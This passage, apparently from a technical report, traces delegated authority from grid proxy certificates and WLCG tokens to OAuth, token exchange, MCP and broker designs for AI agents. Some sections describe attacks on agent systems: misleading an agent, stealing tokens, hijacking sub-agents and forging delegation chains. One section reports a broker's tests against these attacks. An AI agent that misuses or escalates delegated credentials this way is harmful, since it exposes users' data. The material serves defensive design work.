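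Renewal through MyProxy let a job use short-lived proxies, but only because a longer-lived proxy was stored elsewhere. *Computing Grid Access with Federated Identity* (Dykstra, 2016) describes the arrangement at Fermilab, a US particle physics laboratory. When a user logged in, the software put an unencrypted four-week proxy in MyProxy and a one-week proxy on the user's own disk. The job system then obtained short-lived proxies from MyProxy for as long as the job ran.

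Other people requested proxies with longer lifetimes. A training brief on certificates for GlideinWMS, with sample output from June 2019, tells the reader to request a proxy valid for 3,333 hours and 33 minutes.

| Proxy | Lifetime |
|---|---|
| Default in Welch and colleagues' software | 8 hours |
| On a Fermilab user's disk in 2016 | 1 week |
| In Fermilab's MyProxy store in 2016 | 4 weeks |
| For pilot jobs, as requested in the training brief | 3,333 hours, about 139 days |
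| For the server that manages the pilots, as requested in the same brief | 8,888 hours, about a year |

The lifetime requested for pilot jobs is more than 400 times the default, but that doesn't prove proxies of that length were in use. In the sample output, the collaboration's server cut its membership statement to five days, and the proxy itself had about 347 hours (two weeks) left. Even two weeks is a long time for a credential that nobody can cancel separately and that the output labels an "impersonation proxy".

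### Pilot jobs and the missing user

A physicist may submit thousands of jobs at once, and in the original design the site checked the same credentials again for each one. The *Report of the Snowmass 2013 Computing Frontier Working Group on Distributed Computing* (2013) calls this obviously inefficient and describes the pilot job, a solution that was already spreading.

1. The collaboration's central service sends a pilot job to a site, with a credential that belongs to the pilot.
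2. The site authenticates the pilot and gives it space on a computer.
3. The pilot checks that the computer is suitable, contacts the collaboration's queue and fetches a user's job.
4. When that job ends, the pilot fetches another, which may belong to someone else.

The site authenticates nobody after the second step, so if one of the jobs attacks another computer, the site can find out which pilot was running but not whose job it had fetched. Similarly, if a company ran one charting agent for all its customers under one credential, Nadia's file store could identify the agent but not the customer it was acting for.

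This conflicted with the policy of the Worldwide LHC Computing Grid (WLCG), which processes data from CERN's Large Hadron Collider. The policy, quoted in WLCG's recommendations on traceability, required sites to be able to identify the source of every action and "the individual who initiated" it. Sites could not safely rely on the pilot's logs for this, because the pilot and the users' jobs could run under the same account on the machine. Dykstra warned that without some separation, users could use the pilot's certificate or one another's, or change the logs.

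For years the official remedy was gLExec. Gordon (2008), in *Pilot Jobs + glexec*, told a WLCG meeting that it was the only candidate. According to *A Mediated Definite Delegation Model allowing for Certified Grid Job Submission* (2011), the pilot obtained the user's own proxy together with the job and gave the proxy to gLExec, which checked it and normally ran the job under a separate local account. The site then had the user's name, and the accounts kept the jobs apart.

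gLExec had several drawbacks. It needed administrator privileges on every machine, and the switch between accounts could confuse the software that kept track of jobs. Collier, Brillault and Bockelmann, in *Developing the Traceability Model to meet the Requirements*, also point out that the site had to rely on the collaboration to supply a proxy that matched the job. A dishonest or faulty pilot could presumably have attached one user's proxy to another user's work. Most collaborations never adopted gLExec.

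Collier and colleagues proposed treating separation and traceability as two problems. Containers, a Linux feature that gives each job its own closed-off view of the machine, can separate jobs without identifying their owners. The collaborations already kept detailed logs to find faults in their own systems, so they could take over identifying users. WLCG adopted this division. The site traces an action to a collaboration's job, and the collaboration traces that job to a user.

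In a basic test in 2017, all the collaborations could supply enough information to do this, though Collier and colleagues add that searching the logs took time and effort. *Traceability Update* (Brillault, 2019) reports that a more demanding exercise in 2019 turned up several problems, including missing procedures within the collaboration. If a collaboration doesn't suspend a suspect user in time, the site may suspend the whole collaboration, which would stop the work of thousands of innocent people.

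Not every experiment carried out the recommendations in full. WLCG's *Traceability and Isolation WG*, a later status update, records that CMS met all of them. ATLAS, another CERN experiment, ran each user's job in a container, but the job still used the pilot's credentials. ATLAS had also tried reserving each pilot for one user, so the pilot's identity would again have shown whose job was running, but gave up because this slowed down job submission.

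### From identity to permission

WLCG set up a group in 2017 to find a replacement for proxy certificates. Security was only one reason. *Fermilab's Transition to Token Authentication* (Dykstra, Altunay and colleagues, 2025) reports that proxy certificates never came into common use in industry and were getting harder to support. Support for the open-source Globus Toolkit ended in 2018. According to slides from the Morgridge Institute, a research institute in Wisconsin, the Globus developers also wanted to leave the Grid Security Infrastructure. HTCondor, the job scheduler that much of the grid runs on, dropped certificate logins from its new feature releases in October 2021. EGI (2023) told its sites to stay on HTCondor's long-term version for the time being, which kept certificate logins until May 2023.

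The replacement is a signed piece of text called a JSON Web Token. The SciTokens project began developing these tokens for science around 2018, and WLCG published a common format in September 2019. The collaboration runs a server that issues the tokens. Each token states what its holder may do (the scope), which services may accept it (the audience), and when it expires. A token might allow its holder to read files under one directory at one storage site for the next hour.

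A site that received a proxy certificate identified the user and then decided what to allow. With a token, the experiment authorizes an operation "independent of the bearer", as *CMS Token Transition* (Bockelman, Chauhan and colleagues, 2025) puts it. Such tokens resemble the capabilities that Hardy recommended after the compiler overwrote the billing file.

Tokens also address the problem that made restricted proxies fail. A restricted proxy added an optional policy to a name that already carried full rights, and every issuer could choose a different policy language. A token's scope is itself the permission, so a storage service that ignored it would have no user account to fall back on. Most of the experiments write scopes in WLCG's common format. Tokens still required work inside each application. Developers of storage and transfer software spent several years adding support for them,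 and this time they had to because the old system was going away.

### Running for days on a three-hour token

Since early 2023, Fermilab has used tokens for all the grid jobs it starts. The access tokens that jobs present to services last three hours, because they travel widely and are the easiest to steal. Dykstra and colleagues chose not to make that lifetime shorter, so that staff have some time to step in if a service fails. A job that runs longer than three hours therefore needs new access tokens while it runs.

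1. The user logs in once through a web browser. The issuer returns a refresh token, which lasts four weeks and can be renewed without limit.
2. A secure server called a vault keeps the refresh token. The job scheduler gets only a vault token, which allows it to ask the vault for access tokens.
3. While the job runs, the scheduler regularly requests a new access token and sends it to the job.

Nadia could board her flight after the first step. The job never holds the refresh token, so an attacker who broke into the machine running it would get at most three hours' access from each stolen token. But the vault holds credentials that last much longer, as the MyProxy server did before it. For scripts with no human user, Fermilab runs another service that holds long-lived Kerberos credentials and uses them to renew the vault tokens.

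GlideinWMS was one of the first systems to move from proxies to tokens, and the move was harder than expected. Mambelli and colleagues call the old proxies "omnipresent and all-capable". A single proxy let the pilot enter a site, join the collaboration's pool of machines and access the storage. The developers had to create a separate credential for each of these purposes. They also began to issue a different token for every site, so that an intruder couldn't use a token taken from one site at another.

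In August 2019 the technical lead of OSG, a US grid, announced that it intended to drop certificates by early 2020. GlideinWMS finished moving to tokens at the end of 2022. Each time the developers removed proxies from one place, they found something else that depended on them, such as audit logs or accounting.

Tokens also introduced a new way for jobs to fail. In one production pool, the central server restarted and lost its record of open connections. The pilots had always reconnected after such restarts, but this time their tokens had expired, so they all failed, along with the jobs they were running. A proxy would normally have lasted long enough for them to reconnect. Mambelli and colleagues still described token renewal as a problem when they wrote up the transition.

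### Narrow, short-lived or cheap to issue

WLCG tested tokens in February 2024, in a twelve-day exercise with many millions of file transfers. *WLCG transition from X.509 to Tokens* (Dack, Agostini and colleagues) reports that requests to exchange and refresh tokens overloaded some servers. A transfer can wait in a queue for several days, so the transfer service had to keep renewing tokens for files that hadn't started to move.

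Bockelman and colleagues report that CMS moved an average of 900,000 files a day in 2024 and that its transfer software used seven tokens per transfer. Separate tokens for every file would mean over six million tokens a day, or about 70 a second. If each token covers a whole dataset instead, CMS needs about 50,000 a day with one-hour lifetimes and 40,000 with one-week lifetimes. For CMS, narrowing the scope of tokens therefore increases the number needed much more than shortening their lifetimes does.

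After the exercise, the two largest experiments, CMS and ATLAS, chose different kinds of tokens. CMS uses tokens that cover a whole dataset and refreshes them as needed. ATLAS uses tokens for individual files but lets them last several days, so it doesn't have to refresh them. A thief could use a CMS token on more files and an ATLAS token for longer.

Ellis and Elmsheuser (2026), in *Introduction and News*, summarise how narrow the experiments' data tokens were in June 2026.

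| Experiment | A read token covers | A write token covers |
|---|---|---|
| ALICE | One file in one place | One file in one place, for one user |
| ATLAS | Any file in one place | One file in one place |
| CMS | Any file in any place | One dataset, at any site |
| LHCb | One file in one place | One file in one place |

People don't always use the fine restrictions that a token format permits. A CMS read token, for example, works for every file everywhere. It can't change or delete anything, whereas a full proxy could if its user could. Such broad read access may be reasonable for physics data that the whole collaboration shares, but it would be a poor choice for a company's file store that contains payroll.

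ALICE has issued its own data tokens from the same system that manages its files for two decades. ATLAS has tested this approach and LHCb intends to, because it avoids relying on a separate token server at busy times.

### What tokens gave up

That dependence is one of the main drawbacks. A week-long proxy keeps working through a long failure of the server that issued its membership statement. Bockelman and colleagues calculate that with one-week tokens, CMS could tolerate nearly a few days of token system failures a year. With one-hour tokens, the system has to be available 99.7% of the time, which allows about 26 hours of downtime a year. WLCG (2024) slides on file transfers describe the combination of transfer, data-management and token services as "a fragile system of many levers".

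Cancelling a token early is also difficult. *Early recommendations from the Token Trust and Traceability WG* (Doidge, 2024) describes two ways a service can check a token. If the service asks the issuer each time, the issuer can revoke the token but has to answer a large number of queries. If the service verifies the signature itself, nobody can revoke the token, and banning the user may only prevent the next refresh. The old proxies could at least be revoked through the user's long-term certificate.

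Grid tokens are bearer tokens, so every service that receives one gets a usable copy, whereas a proxy certificate was useless without its private key. Tokens are also short strings that people can easily paste into the wrong place or leave in a log.

Tokens didn't restore the missing record of delegations either. The sample token that Doidge shows has fields for the issuer, the user's ID and the program that requested it, but none for programs that passed it on. The ID may be a code that means nothing to the site, in which case the site has to ask the issuer who the person is. Proxies at least contained the name of the person whose certificate had signed them. Issuers now also hold much of the power to ban users. They partly decide who may read which files, a decision that grids originally left to the institute that owned the storage.

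In *Results from the Token Usage Risk Assessment*, Doidge (2026) reports a working group's ratings of eleven threats, each scored as impact times likelihood, up to a maximum of 25. The group gave its highest score, 12, to badly configured access to data and to two kinds of misuse involving privileged users. Leaked or forged tokens scored 8, and gaps in the audit logs scored 6. The scores are the members' judgments, not counts of incidents, but Doidge adds that wrongly configured storage had not been uncommon in the experiments' experience. A narrow token gives little protection if the storage service applies its scope incorrectly.

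### Two credentials at once

The transition is still incomplete in 2026. Litmaath (2025), in *Progress in the WLCG Transition to Tokens*, reported that about half of ATLAS file transfers and 5% of CMS file transfers used tokens in September 2025. The plan at that time was for CMS to run grid jobs with tokens alone by the third quarter of 2026 and for WLCG to finish phasing out certificates in early 2028. Under an earlier timetable, users would have stopped needing certificates by March 2026, but in August 2026 the minutes of Doidge's working group, *Token Trust & Traceability WG* (2026), recorded an expectation that user certificates would be gone "in a few years". The group was still drafting its policy on which token issuers to trust.

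Until then, many jobs carry both a token and a proxy. Litmaath reports that when a CMS job in the token tests fails to upload its results with a token, it retries with its proxy. Some accounting software also still reads the proxy to identify a job's collaboration, so the experiments on CERN's collider can keep attaching one even where the pilots no longer need it. An intruder who takes over such a job can ignore the narrow token and use the proxy.

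## How do AI agents receive a user's authority today?

Many companies now run AI agents on credentials that carry all of a user's rights, or on keys that don't identify a user. Grid projects spent years replacing credentials of the first kind.

### Keys, borrowed logins and delegation

The quickest way to connect an agent to a service is an API key, a fixed string that the service issues to a program. According to NIST's August 2026 blog post *Back to the Future*, a key gives broad access to the service and works for anyone who has it, and people often leave keys in configuration files and logs. If Nadia's company shares one key among six agents, the file store can't distinguish between them, and an administrator can't block one without blocking all six.

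An agent can also borrow the user's login. According to NIST, people commonly give agents their personal and work passwords. Some run the agent on their own computer under their own account, so every command it issues counts as theirs. A less obvious form of borrowing is passing on a legitimate token. For example, the report agent receives a token for Nadia's files and passes it unchanged to the chart agent and to every tool it calls. Each recipient can then do whatever the report agent could, and the store receives the same token whichever of them calls.

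True delegation seems to be the exception. *AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) cites figures from an earlier report that only 21.9% of organisations treat agents as principals in their own right, and 45.6% run them on shared API keys. The share that practises delegation may be lower than 21.9%, because an agent can have its own identity without a credential that shows whom it acts for.

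The toolkits that developers use to build agents don't correct this. In *Delegation Without Trust*, Dantuluri and Sundi (2026) ran a scripted agent in one popular toolkit, LangGraph, and inspected the code of two others, CrewAI and AutoGen. By default, none of the three limits what an agent can do with its credentials or narrows them when the agent brings in another. The toolkits aren't presented as authorization systems, so the developer has to add these limits. A separate audit in 2026 reached the same conclusion about LangGraph.

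### How OAuth works

OAuth lets a person give a program limited access to an account without sharing their password. For example, a calendar service can use it to read someone's itinerary from an airline. If the report agent uses OAuth, Nadia's Thursday evening goes like this.

1. The agent sends Nadia's browser to her company's authorization server, with a list of the permissions it wants. OAuth calls these permissions scopes.
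2. Nadia logs in at the authorization server and approves read access to the sales folder. The agent never sees her password.
3. The server sends her browser back to the agent with a one-time code, and the agent trades the code for an access token. An added check called PKCE ensures that only the program that started the login can redeem the code.
4. The agent presents the access token to the file store, which checks it and returns the spreadsheet.

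The authorization server can also issue a refresh token, which the agent uses to get new access tokens after Nadia has boarded her flight. South and colleagues consider this continued access without the user present a key requirement behind OAuth. They contrast OAuth with Kerberos, which they describe as built mainly for a person at a computer. However, renewable Kerberos tickets also let a job continue without its user.

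OAuth identifies the agent only as a client, and each authorization server assigns it a separate identifier. Hardt (2026), in *AAuth Protocol*, points out that a client identifier from Google is not valid at GitHub. So the report agent has no single name that the file store, the chart firm and Nadia's company would all recognise.

### Exchanging one token for another

Ordinary OAuth covers the delegation from Nadia to the report agent. For the next delegation, from the report agent to the chart agent, the token exchange standard by Jones and colleagues lets a program trade a token it has received for one it can use elsewhere. Suppose the report agent has obtained such a token, meant for the chart agent, from the company's authorization server.

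```json
{
  "iss": "company-login",
  "aud": "chart-agent",
  "exp": 1796950800,
  "scope": "read-march-spreadsheet",
  "sub": "nadia",
  "act": { "sub": "report-agent" },
  "may_act": { "sub": "chart-agent" }
}
```

The first four fields, or claims, give the issuer, the intended recipient (the audience), the expiry time and the permission. The expiry time, written in seconds since 1970, is 1 a.m. on a Friday in December 2026. The last three claims describe the delegation. The *sub* claim identifies the subject, whose authority the token carries. The *act* claim identifies the actor, the program now acting for the subject, and *may_act* identifies a program allowed to become the actor. The exchange works as follows.

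1. The report agent sends this token to the chart agent along with its request.
2. The chart agent sends the token to the authorization server as the "subject token". It adds an "actor token" that proves its own identity, and asks for permission to read the spreadsheet in the file store.
3. The authorization server checks both tokens, confirms that *may_act* identifies the chart agent, and applies any rules of its own.
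4. It returns a new token with the file store as its audience. Nadia is still the subject, but the actor is now the chart agent, and the report agent appears inside the *act* claim as the previous actor.
5. The chart agent presents the new token to the file store.

The chart agent can't skip the exchange and use the first token at the store, because a store that checks the token's audience will reject it.

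The standard supports impersonation as well as delegation. If the chart agent sends only the subject token, the new token will typically identify only Nadia. A company can therefore adopt token exchange and still have logs that record the agent's actions as Nadia's.

The token's *may_act* claim has to name the chart agent before the exchange, but the report agent may not choose a charting service until midnight. The claim is optional, so the authorization server can rely on its own rules instead. Either way, the server must be able to authenticate an agent that belongs to another firm. The standard also lets the server set its own rules for how far each exchange narrows the rights.

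### Stolen tokens and tokens tied to a key

A data theft in August 2025 showed the risk of one company storing bearer tokens for many customers. Drift, a chat agent owned by the software company Salesloft, talks to visitors on its customers' websites. It held OAuth tokens for the Salesforce accounts that many customers had connected to it, which contain sales and support records. Google's Threat Intelligence Group reported that from 8 August to at least 18 August, an intruder used stolen Drift tokens to export large amounts of data from many companies' Salesforce accounts. The intruder then searched the data for more credentials, such as passwords and cloud access keys. On 20 August, Salesloft and Salesforce revoked all of Drift's tokens.

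The intruder didn't need a flaw in Salesforce's own platform or any customer's password. Salesforce received valid tokens and accepted them.

An extension called DPoP (Demonstrating Proof of Possession) ties an access token to a key.

1. The agent creates a key pair and proves to the authorization server that it has the private key when it requests a token.
2. The server puts a fingerprint of the public key in the token.
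3. With every request to the file store, the agent signs a short statement that contains the time and the address and type of the request.
4. The store checks the signature and confirms that the key matches the fingerprint.

A Kerberos client does much the same when it encrypts a timestamp with its session key. This step is part of the basic Kerberos protocol, but in OAuth it is an optional addition that works only if the agent, the authorization server and the store all support it.

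Another extension ties the token to the certificate that the agent uses for its encrypted connection. Hardt notes that this fails if the encrypted connection ends at a machine in front of the store, such as a company's web proxy. In September 2026, the group that maintains OAuth discussed a proposal to use a general standard for signing web requests, but Flanagan (2026) cautions in *OAuth Is Asking What Authorization Needs to Become* that discussion doesn't mean acceptance.

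Tying Drift's tokens to keys would have helped only if the intruder couldn't also get the keys. When Dantuluri and Sundi tested a similar case in their system, a stolen token was useless to a program with a different identity, but it worked for an attacker who could also present the victim's identity. A company that stores each key next to its token therefore gains little protection.

### Connecting agents to tools

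Many agents reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic introduced as a common way to connect language models to data and services. An MCP server offers tools that the agent can call, such as "search the sales folder". The first version of MCP had no authentication. According to *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (South, 2025), a white paper for the OpenID Foundation, MCP's developers then settled on OAuth 2.1. This is a revision of the OAuth standard that the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) hasn't finished.

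MCP's authorization rules, last revised on 28 July 2026, treat the MCP server as an OAuth resource server, a service that accepts access tokens and protects data or tools. The agent has to request each token for a particular server, so a token for the charting tool won't work at the payroll tool. The server checks the token itself rather than leaving this to the language model. South writes that the specification recommends a separate authorization server for logins and permissions, which lets a company manage them in one place.

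These rules cover only the connection between the agent and the MCP server. Suppose an MCP server provides access to Nadia's file store. It accepts the report agent's token, but then needs its own credential to open the spreadsheet. South reports that developers often build this second step themselves. If they give the server one API key for the whole store, the server can become a confused deputy, like a web server that queries a database under its own name.

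Registration has been another weak point. MCP allowed programs to register themselves automatically so that any agent could connect to any server. A registration doesn't have to be traceable to a known developer or company, so the server's operator may not know whom to contact when an agent misbehaves. One proposed alternative is for each program to publish a description of itself at a web address its owner controls.

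Many operators don't follow the rules. Dantuluri and Sundi cite a 2026 study by Zhou and colleagues of 7,973 MCP servers on the public internet. More than 40% offered tools without authentication. Zhou's team also tested 119 servers that used OAuth and found at least one authentication flaw in each.

### A broker outside the model

Dantuluri and Sundi argue that an agent system should stay within its limits even if an attacker controls everything the language model writes. Their eight requirements include a record of who delegated to whom, rights that can only narrow, tokens tied to their holder, quick revocation, and decisions made outside the model. None of the nine standards and token formats they examined meets all eight, so they combined existing techniques in a broker, a program that stands between agents and tools.

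1. Each agent proves its identity to the broker with a short-lived credential from the system it runs on.
2. Nadia's login produces a token that says what the report agent may do.
3. When the report agent brings in the chart agent, it asks the broker for a new token. The new token has narrower rights, expires soon and works only for the chart agent.
4. The broker checks every tool call against the token, without consulting the language model, and records the delegation chain in a log.
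5. If someone revokes a token, the broker also rejects every token derived from it.

The broker takes part in every hop, much as a Kerberos KDC does, but it also checks each tool call, which a KDC doesn't.

For comparison, they built a system in which every agent shares one broad token and the model decides what to do with it. They tried four kinds of attack on both systems: misleading an agent, stealing a token, gaining extra permissions and taking over a sub-agent. All four succeeded against the shared-token system and failed against the broker. The broker also withstood 11 attacks on its own design and rejected all 200,000 forged tokens. In 2,000 random scenarios with 8,100 possible actions, a compromised sub-agent could perform all 8,100 with the shared token but an average of 1.5 with the broker. Each check took about 2.6 millionths of a second on a laptop.

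These numbers are limited evidence about real agents. The comparison system had none of the eight protections, so its failure was certain. The average of 1.5 reflects how small the delegated tasks were, and Dantuluri and Sundi say that the size of the reduction depends on the setup. They used scripted scenarios with no live language model, and they haven't connected the broker to any of the toolkits. The claim that the broker stops attackers from misleading an agent holds only for actions outside the agent's task. An attacker who gets the chart agent to misuse the one spreadsheet it may read would pass every check.

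Their ratings of the standards also call for caution. One of their tables credits MCP with partial support for revocation and key rotation but none for audit logs, while another reverses these ratings. Both authors work for VotalAI, which sells a product based on the same principles, and they haven't released the broker's code. Their criticism of the toolkits' defaults is easier to accept because anyone can read the toolkits' code.

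### A delegation signed by the user

A server writes the delegation in both the broker and token exchange, but South and colleagues propose that the user sign it. Their design adds two tokens to the ID token, which a login service called an OpenID provider already issues to describe a user.

| Token | What it contains |
|---|---|
| User's ID token | Information about Nadia from the login service |
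| Agent-ID token | A unique identifier for the report agent and, optionally, details such as its abilities and known limitations |
| Delegation token | Nadia's signed permission for the agent to act for her, with its limits and expiry time |

Nadia logs in and registers the agent with the login service. Registration could happen automatically when she creates the agent. She then signs the delegation token, which refers to the other two, for instance by a cryptographic fingerprint. The delegation token can also include an address for checking whether she has revoked it and another where services can report what the agent did. The file store verifies all three tokens before it opens a file.

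Neuman's delegate proxy was also built around a user-signed statement listing who may use it. The main additions are a description of the agent and reliance on a login service that many websites already support. But Nadia needs a signing key, and grid users found keys and certificates hard to manage.

Nadia also has to express the limits in a form that the store can enforce. South and colleagues suggest that she write an instruction such as "read the sales folder, but nothing about payroll". A language model turns it into a formal list of folders, which she corrects and approves. The store enforces this list rather than have a model interpret her instruction, because ordinary language is too ambiguous and attackers can mislead a model. South and colleagues prefer limits on resources, such as folders and databases, to limits on tasks, because a program can check a folder name much more easily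 than it can check whether an action belongs to "preparing a report". Nadia still has to notice if the list includes a folder it shouldn't.

### When the user can't answer

The OpenID Foundation paper also recommends tokens that identify both the user and the agent. In it, South concludes that OAuth already works well for an agent that uses several tools inside one company while its user is present. OAuth can fall short when work crosses company boundaries or continues after the user has left, and the work on Nadia's report does both.

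For approvals that come up later, South recommends an OpenID standard called CIBA. The agent asks the authorization server, which sends a request to the user's phone. The agent can continue with other work and either check back for the answer or have the server notify it. Nadia's phone is in flight mode, so she wouldn't see the request until she landed, possibly after the report was due.

She could approve more in advance if the credential limited the possible damage. South suggests tokens that allow only a fixed number of operations, because an expiry time is a poor limit for an agent that can make hundreds of requests in seconds. Neuman described similar limits in 1993, in the form of quota and accept-once restrictions. In Google's Agent Payments Protocol, the user signs an "intent mandate" that sets conditions for a purchase. The agent can then approve a purchase itself if it meets those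 conditions exactly.

OAuth helps less with two other kinds of agent. One works for a team whose members have different permissions, and South knows of no popular protocol that supports this. The other operates websites through a browser, clicking buttons as a person would. The website has almost no way to tell the agent from its user, so the agent impersonates the user regardless of which tokens it holds.

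### Which proposals have official status?

Anyone can submit an individual draft to the IETF, and it has no formal standing. If an IETF working group adopts a draft, the group takes over its development but can still change the text completely or abandon it. Every draft expires after six months unless someone updates or replaces it.

| Work | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| OAuth 2.0, token exchange, DPoP | Published IETF standards |
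| AIMS | Draft adopted by the IETF's WIMSE working group |
| AAuth (Hardt) | Individual draft, active until March 2027 |
| AAuth (Rosenberg and White) | Individual draft, expired in April 2026 |
| Workload Authorization Grant | Individual draft, active until May 2027 |
| NIST's agent identity project | Planned, following a concept paper |
| Delegation token, OpenID Foundation paper | Research proposal and white paper, not standards |

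AIMS is the only adopted draft among these. It began as *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026), an individual draft by engineers from companies including Amazon Web Services, OpenAI and Okta. By 9 September the WIMSE group, which works on identities for running programs, had replaced it with its own draft. Kasselman and colleagues described how to apply existing standards to agents and where gaps remain, but didn't define a new protocol. Otsuka and colleagues noted in April that its security sections were still unfinished.

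Two unrelated drafts share the name AAuth. *AAuth* (Rosenberg and White, 2025) covers agents that people reach by phone or text message, where there is no browser for the usual OAuth login. Hardt, who edited the original OAuth 2.0 standard, proposes a larger change in which every agent has its own key and signs every request, so no credential is a bearer token. In his draft, Nadia would choose a "person server" to represent her.

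1. The report agent gets a token from the person server that identifies Nadia to the file store.
2. The store replies with a signed statement of the access the agent needs.
3. The agent takes this statement to the person server, which asks Nadia or applies rules she has approved.
4. The person server issues a token for that access, and the agent uses it at the store.

If the store has its own policy server, the person server gets the final token from there.

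Hardt disagrees with the OpenID Foundation paper about what information the store should receive. Earlier versions of the draft recorded the delegation chain in an *act* claim, which Hardt later removed. Hardt argues that the store has no relationship with the agents further up the chain and doesn't need a record of which tools Nadia uses. Keeping that record on the person server protects her privacy, but the store then can't investigate a leak without the person server's help. Hardt also writes that the store can already identify the caller, because the caller signs each request. But elsewhere the draft deliberately withholds the agent's identifier from the store when a person server is involved. The store then receives Nadia's identity and a key, which is close to impersonation.

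The *Workload Authorization Grant* (Campbell, 2026), with co-authors from Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies, covers only agents acting for themselves. An administrator configures the authorization server once to trust a platform that hosts agents. Any agent on that platform can then identify itself and request tokens without a separate setup. Nadia's company could recognise the chart firm's agent this way, as token exchange requires, but Nadia's authority would still have to come from another mechanism. The paper says that the work is exploratory and doesn't represent the plans of its authors' employers.

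NIST's work is at an earlier stage. In a February concept paper, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and Artificial Intelligence Agent Identity and Authorization*, Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) proposed a project to show how existing identity standards can work for agents, and invited comments until 2 April. Galluzzo (2026) reported over 600 formal responses in a November conference session, *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*, and still described the project as planned.

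### Counterparts in Kerberos and grids

Most of these parts have a counterpart in the older systems, but the match is rarely exact.

| Part | Kerberos counterpart | Grid counterpart | Where the match fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authorization server | KDC | VOMS server, for membership only | A KDC issues every ticket in its domain, but an agent may face a different authorization server at each company |
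| Access token | Service ticket | Proxy certificate | Tickets and proxies need a secret key, while many access tokens work for anyone |
| Refresh token | Renewable ticket | Proxy stored in MyProxy | A renewable ticket has a final deadline, but some refresh tokens can be renewed without limit |
| Scope | Restrictions added to a ticket | Policy in a proxy | The older restrictions reduce a user's full rights, while a scope lists the rights granted |
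| Audience | The service's key, which encrypts the ticket | None in an ordinary proxy | A service can't read a ticket meant for another, but it can read such a token and has to reject it |
| Token exchange | S4U2proxy | Signing a further proxy | The KDC follows an administrator's list, a grid job needs no server, and an authorization server sets its own rules |
| *act* claim | Signed list of intermediaries | None | The KDC adds every intermediary, but an authorization server can leave out *act* |
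| *may_act* claim | List on the receiving service's account | None | The Kerberos list applies to all users, while *may_act* applies to one token |
| DPoP | Timestamp encrypted with the session key | Proof of the proxy's private key | DPoP is optional |
| Delegation token of South and colleagues | Proxy ticket | Proxy certificate with a policy | The user signs the new token, whereas the KDC issues a proxy ticket, and a proxy certificate doesn't identify who received it |

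## Can authority be made to shrink at every hop between agents?

When Nadia's report agent brings in the chart agent, attenuation requires that the chart agent get no more of her authority than the report agent has. The same rule applies at every later hop, so Rᵢ₊₁ ⊆ Rᵢ.

As with proxy certificates, the rule covers only inherited authority, since an agent can also have rights from other sources. Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026), in *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, note that delegation between agents can branch and merge. An agent where two branches merge can do more than either agent that delegated to it. The requirement therefore has to apply to each credential separately, not to everything an agent can do.

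Designers disagree about whether authority must shrink at each hop or must only not grow. *Attenuating Authorization Tokens for Agentic Delegation Chains* (Niyikiza, 2026) lets an agent pass on equal or narrower rights. *Credential Delegation Protocol for AI Agents in Multi-System Environments* (Sweeney, 2026) requires each agent to pass on strictly less than it has. Both are individual drafts submitted to the IETF. The stricter rule achieves little by itself. If the report agent may read twelve monthly spreadsheets and the chart agent needs one, a token for eleven would satisfy the rule.

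### Why a record of the chain isn't enough

Token exchange can record the earlier agents in the *act* claim, but the standard treats them as information only. The authorization server could give the chart agent a permission that the report agent never had, and the record of who took part would still be accurate. Kerberos constrained delegation has the same gap.

The record can also be false. Sweeney describes a weakness in token exchange reported to the OAuth working group's mailing list in February 2026. A compromised agent in the middle of a chain can present a user's token from one delegation with an agent's token from another, and the server may then sign a token for a chain that never existed. In Sweeney's design, the server signs a receipt at each hop, linking the old token to the new one and identifying both agents.

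To enforce the requirement, either a server must compare the new rights with the old ones before it issues a token, or the new token must contain the old limits in a form its holder can't remove.

### A server that issues each token

Sweeney's draft builds on token exchange and adds the comparison it lacks. Nadia connects her accounts to a delegation server, which stores their credentials. When the report agent brings in the chart agent, the process goes like this:

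1. The report agent asks the server to delegate to the chart agent. The request lists the operations, the files and any other limits, such as a maximum of ten calls.
2. The server checks that the list is a strict subset of what the report agent's own token allows.
3. The server issues a token tied to the chart agent's key. The draft recommends a lifetime of 15 minutes and allows at most an hour.
4. To read the spreadsheet, the chart agent sends its request to the delegation server. The server checks the token, calls the file store with Nadia's stored credential and returns only the result.

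Like a KDC, this server takes part in every hop, but it also ensures that authority doesn't grow. The agents never hold the credential that opens the file store, so an attacker who misleads one of them can't steal it. But the server holds credentials for every user and every connected service, which makes it at least as attractive a target as a MyProxy server.

In *SAGA*, Syros, Suri and colleagues (2025) built and tested a different kind of central control, a server called the Provider that decides which agents may contact one another. Users register their agents with the Provider and write a contact policy for each. The chart firm's policy, for example, might allow contact from Nadia's company.

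1. The report agent asks the Provider for access to the chart agent.
2. The Provider checks the chart agent's contact policy and returns a one-time key that the chart firm deposited in advance.
3. The report agent presents this key to the chart agent, and both compute a shared secret from it.
4. The chart agent uses the secret to encrypt a token for the report agent. The token has an expiry time and a maximum number of requests.
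5. The agents communicate directly until the token expires or runs out. The report agent then has to get another one-time key.

The added delay depends mainly on how often an agent has to return to the Provider. For m requests and a quota of Q requests per token, Syros and colleagues calculate it as

delay = (round trip to the Provider + cryptography) × ⌈m/Q⌉,

where the brackets mean rounding up. The cryptography took about 7 milliseconds. With the two agents and the Provider on three continents and a quota of ten, they put the delay at 0.165 seconds per task, based partly on published measurements of network speeds. Their shortest task, an expense report, took about 28 seconds, so the delay was less than 0.6% of the total. If each visit to the Provider costs 0.165 seconds, 100 requests would add 1.65 seconds with a quota of ten and 16.5 seconds with a quota of one. A larger quota saves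 time but gives an intruder more requests before the next check.

SAGA has a central server, but it does not make authority shrink at each hop. Its token limits how long and how often the report agent may call the chart agent, but not which of Nadia's files the chart agent may read. If the chart agent contacts a third agent, the third agent's own policy sets the quota, which can be larger than the one the chart agent gave the report agent. SAGA limits who can reach an agent, which is useful against strangers, but it would need something like Sweeney's comparison to control what authority agents pass on.

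### A token that its holder can narrow

Grid proxy certificates let a job delegate without contacting a server. Macaroons, which Birgisson, Politz and colleagues developed mainly at Google (*Macaroons*, 2014), do this with much less computation. They rely on a keyed hash, a function H that turns a secret key and a message into a short code. Only someone who knows the key can compute the code, and nobody can recover the key from the code.

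Suppose the file store has a secret key K and issues a macaroon with the identifier "grant 8241". It computes the first code, and each restriction then adds another:

t₀ = H(K, "grant 8241")

t₁ = H(t₀, "read the sales folder until Friday noon")

t₂ = H(t₁, "March spreadsheet only, until 1 a.m.")

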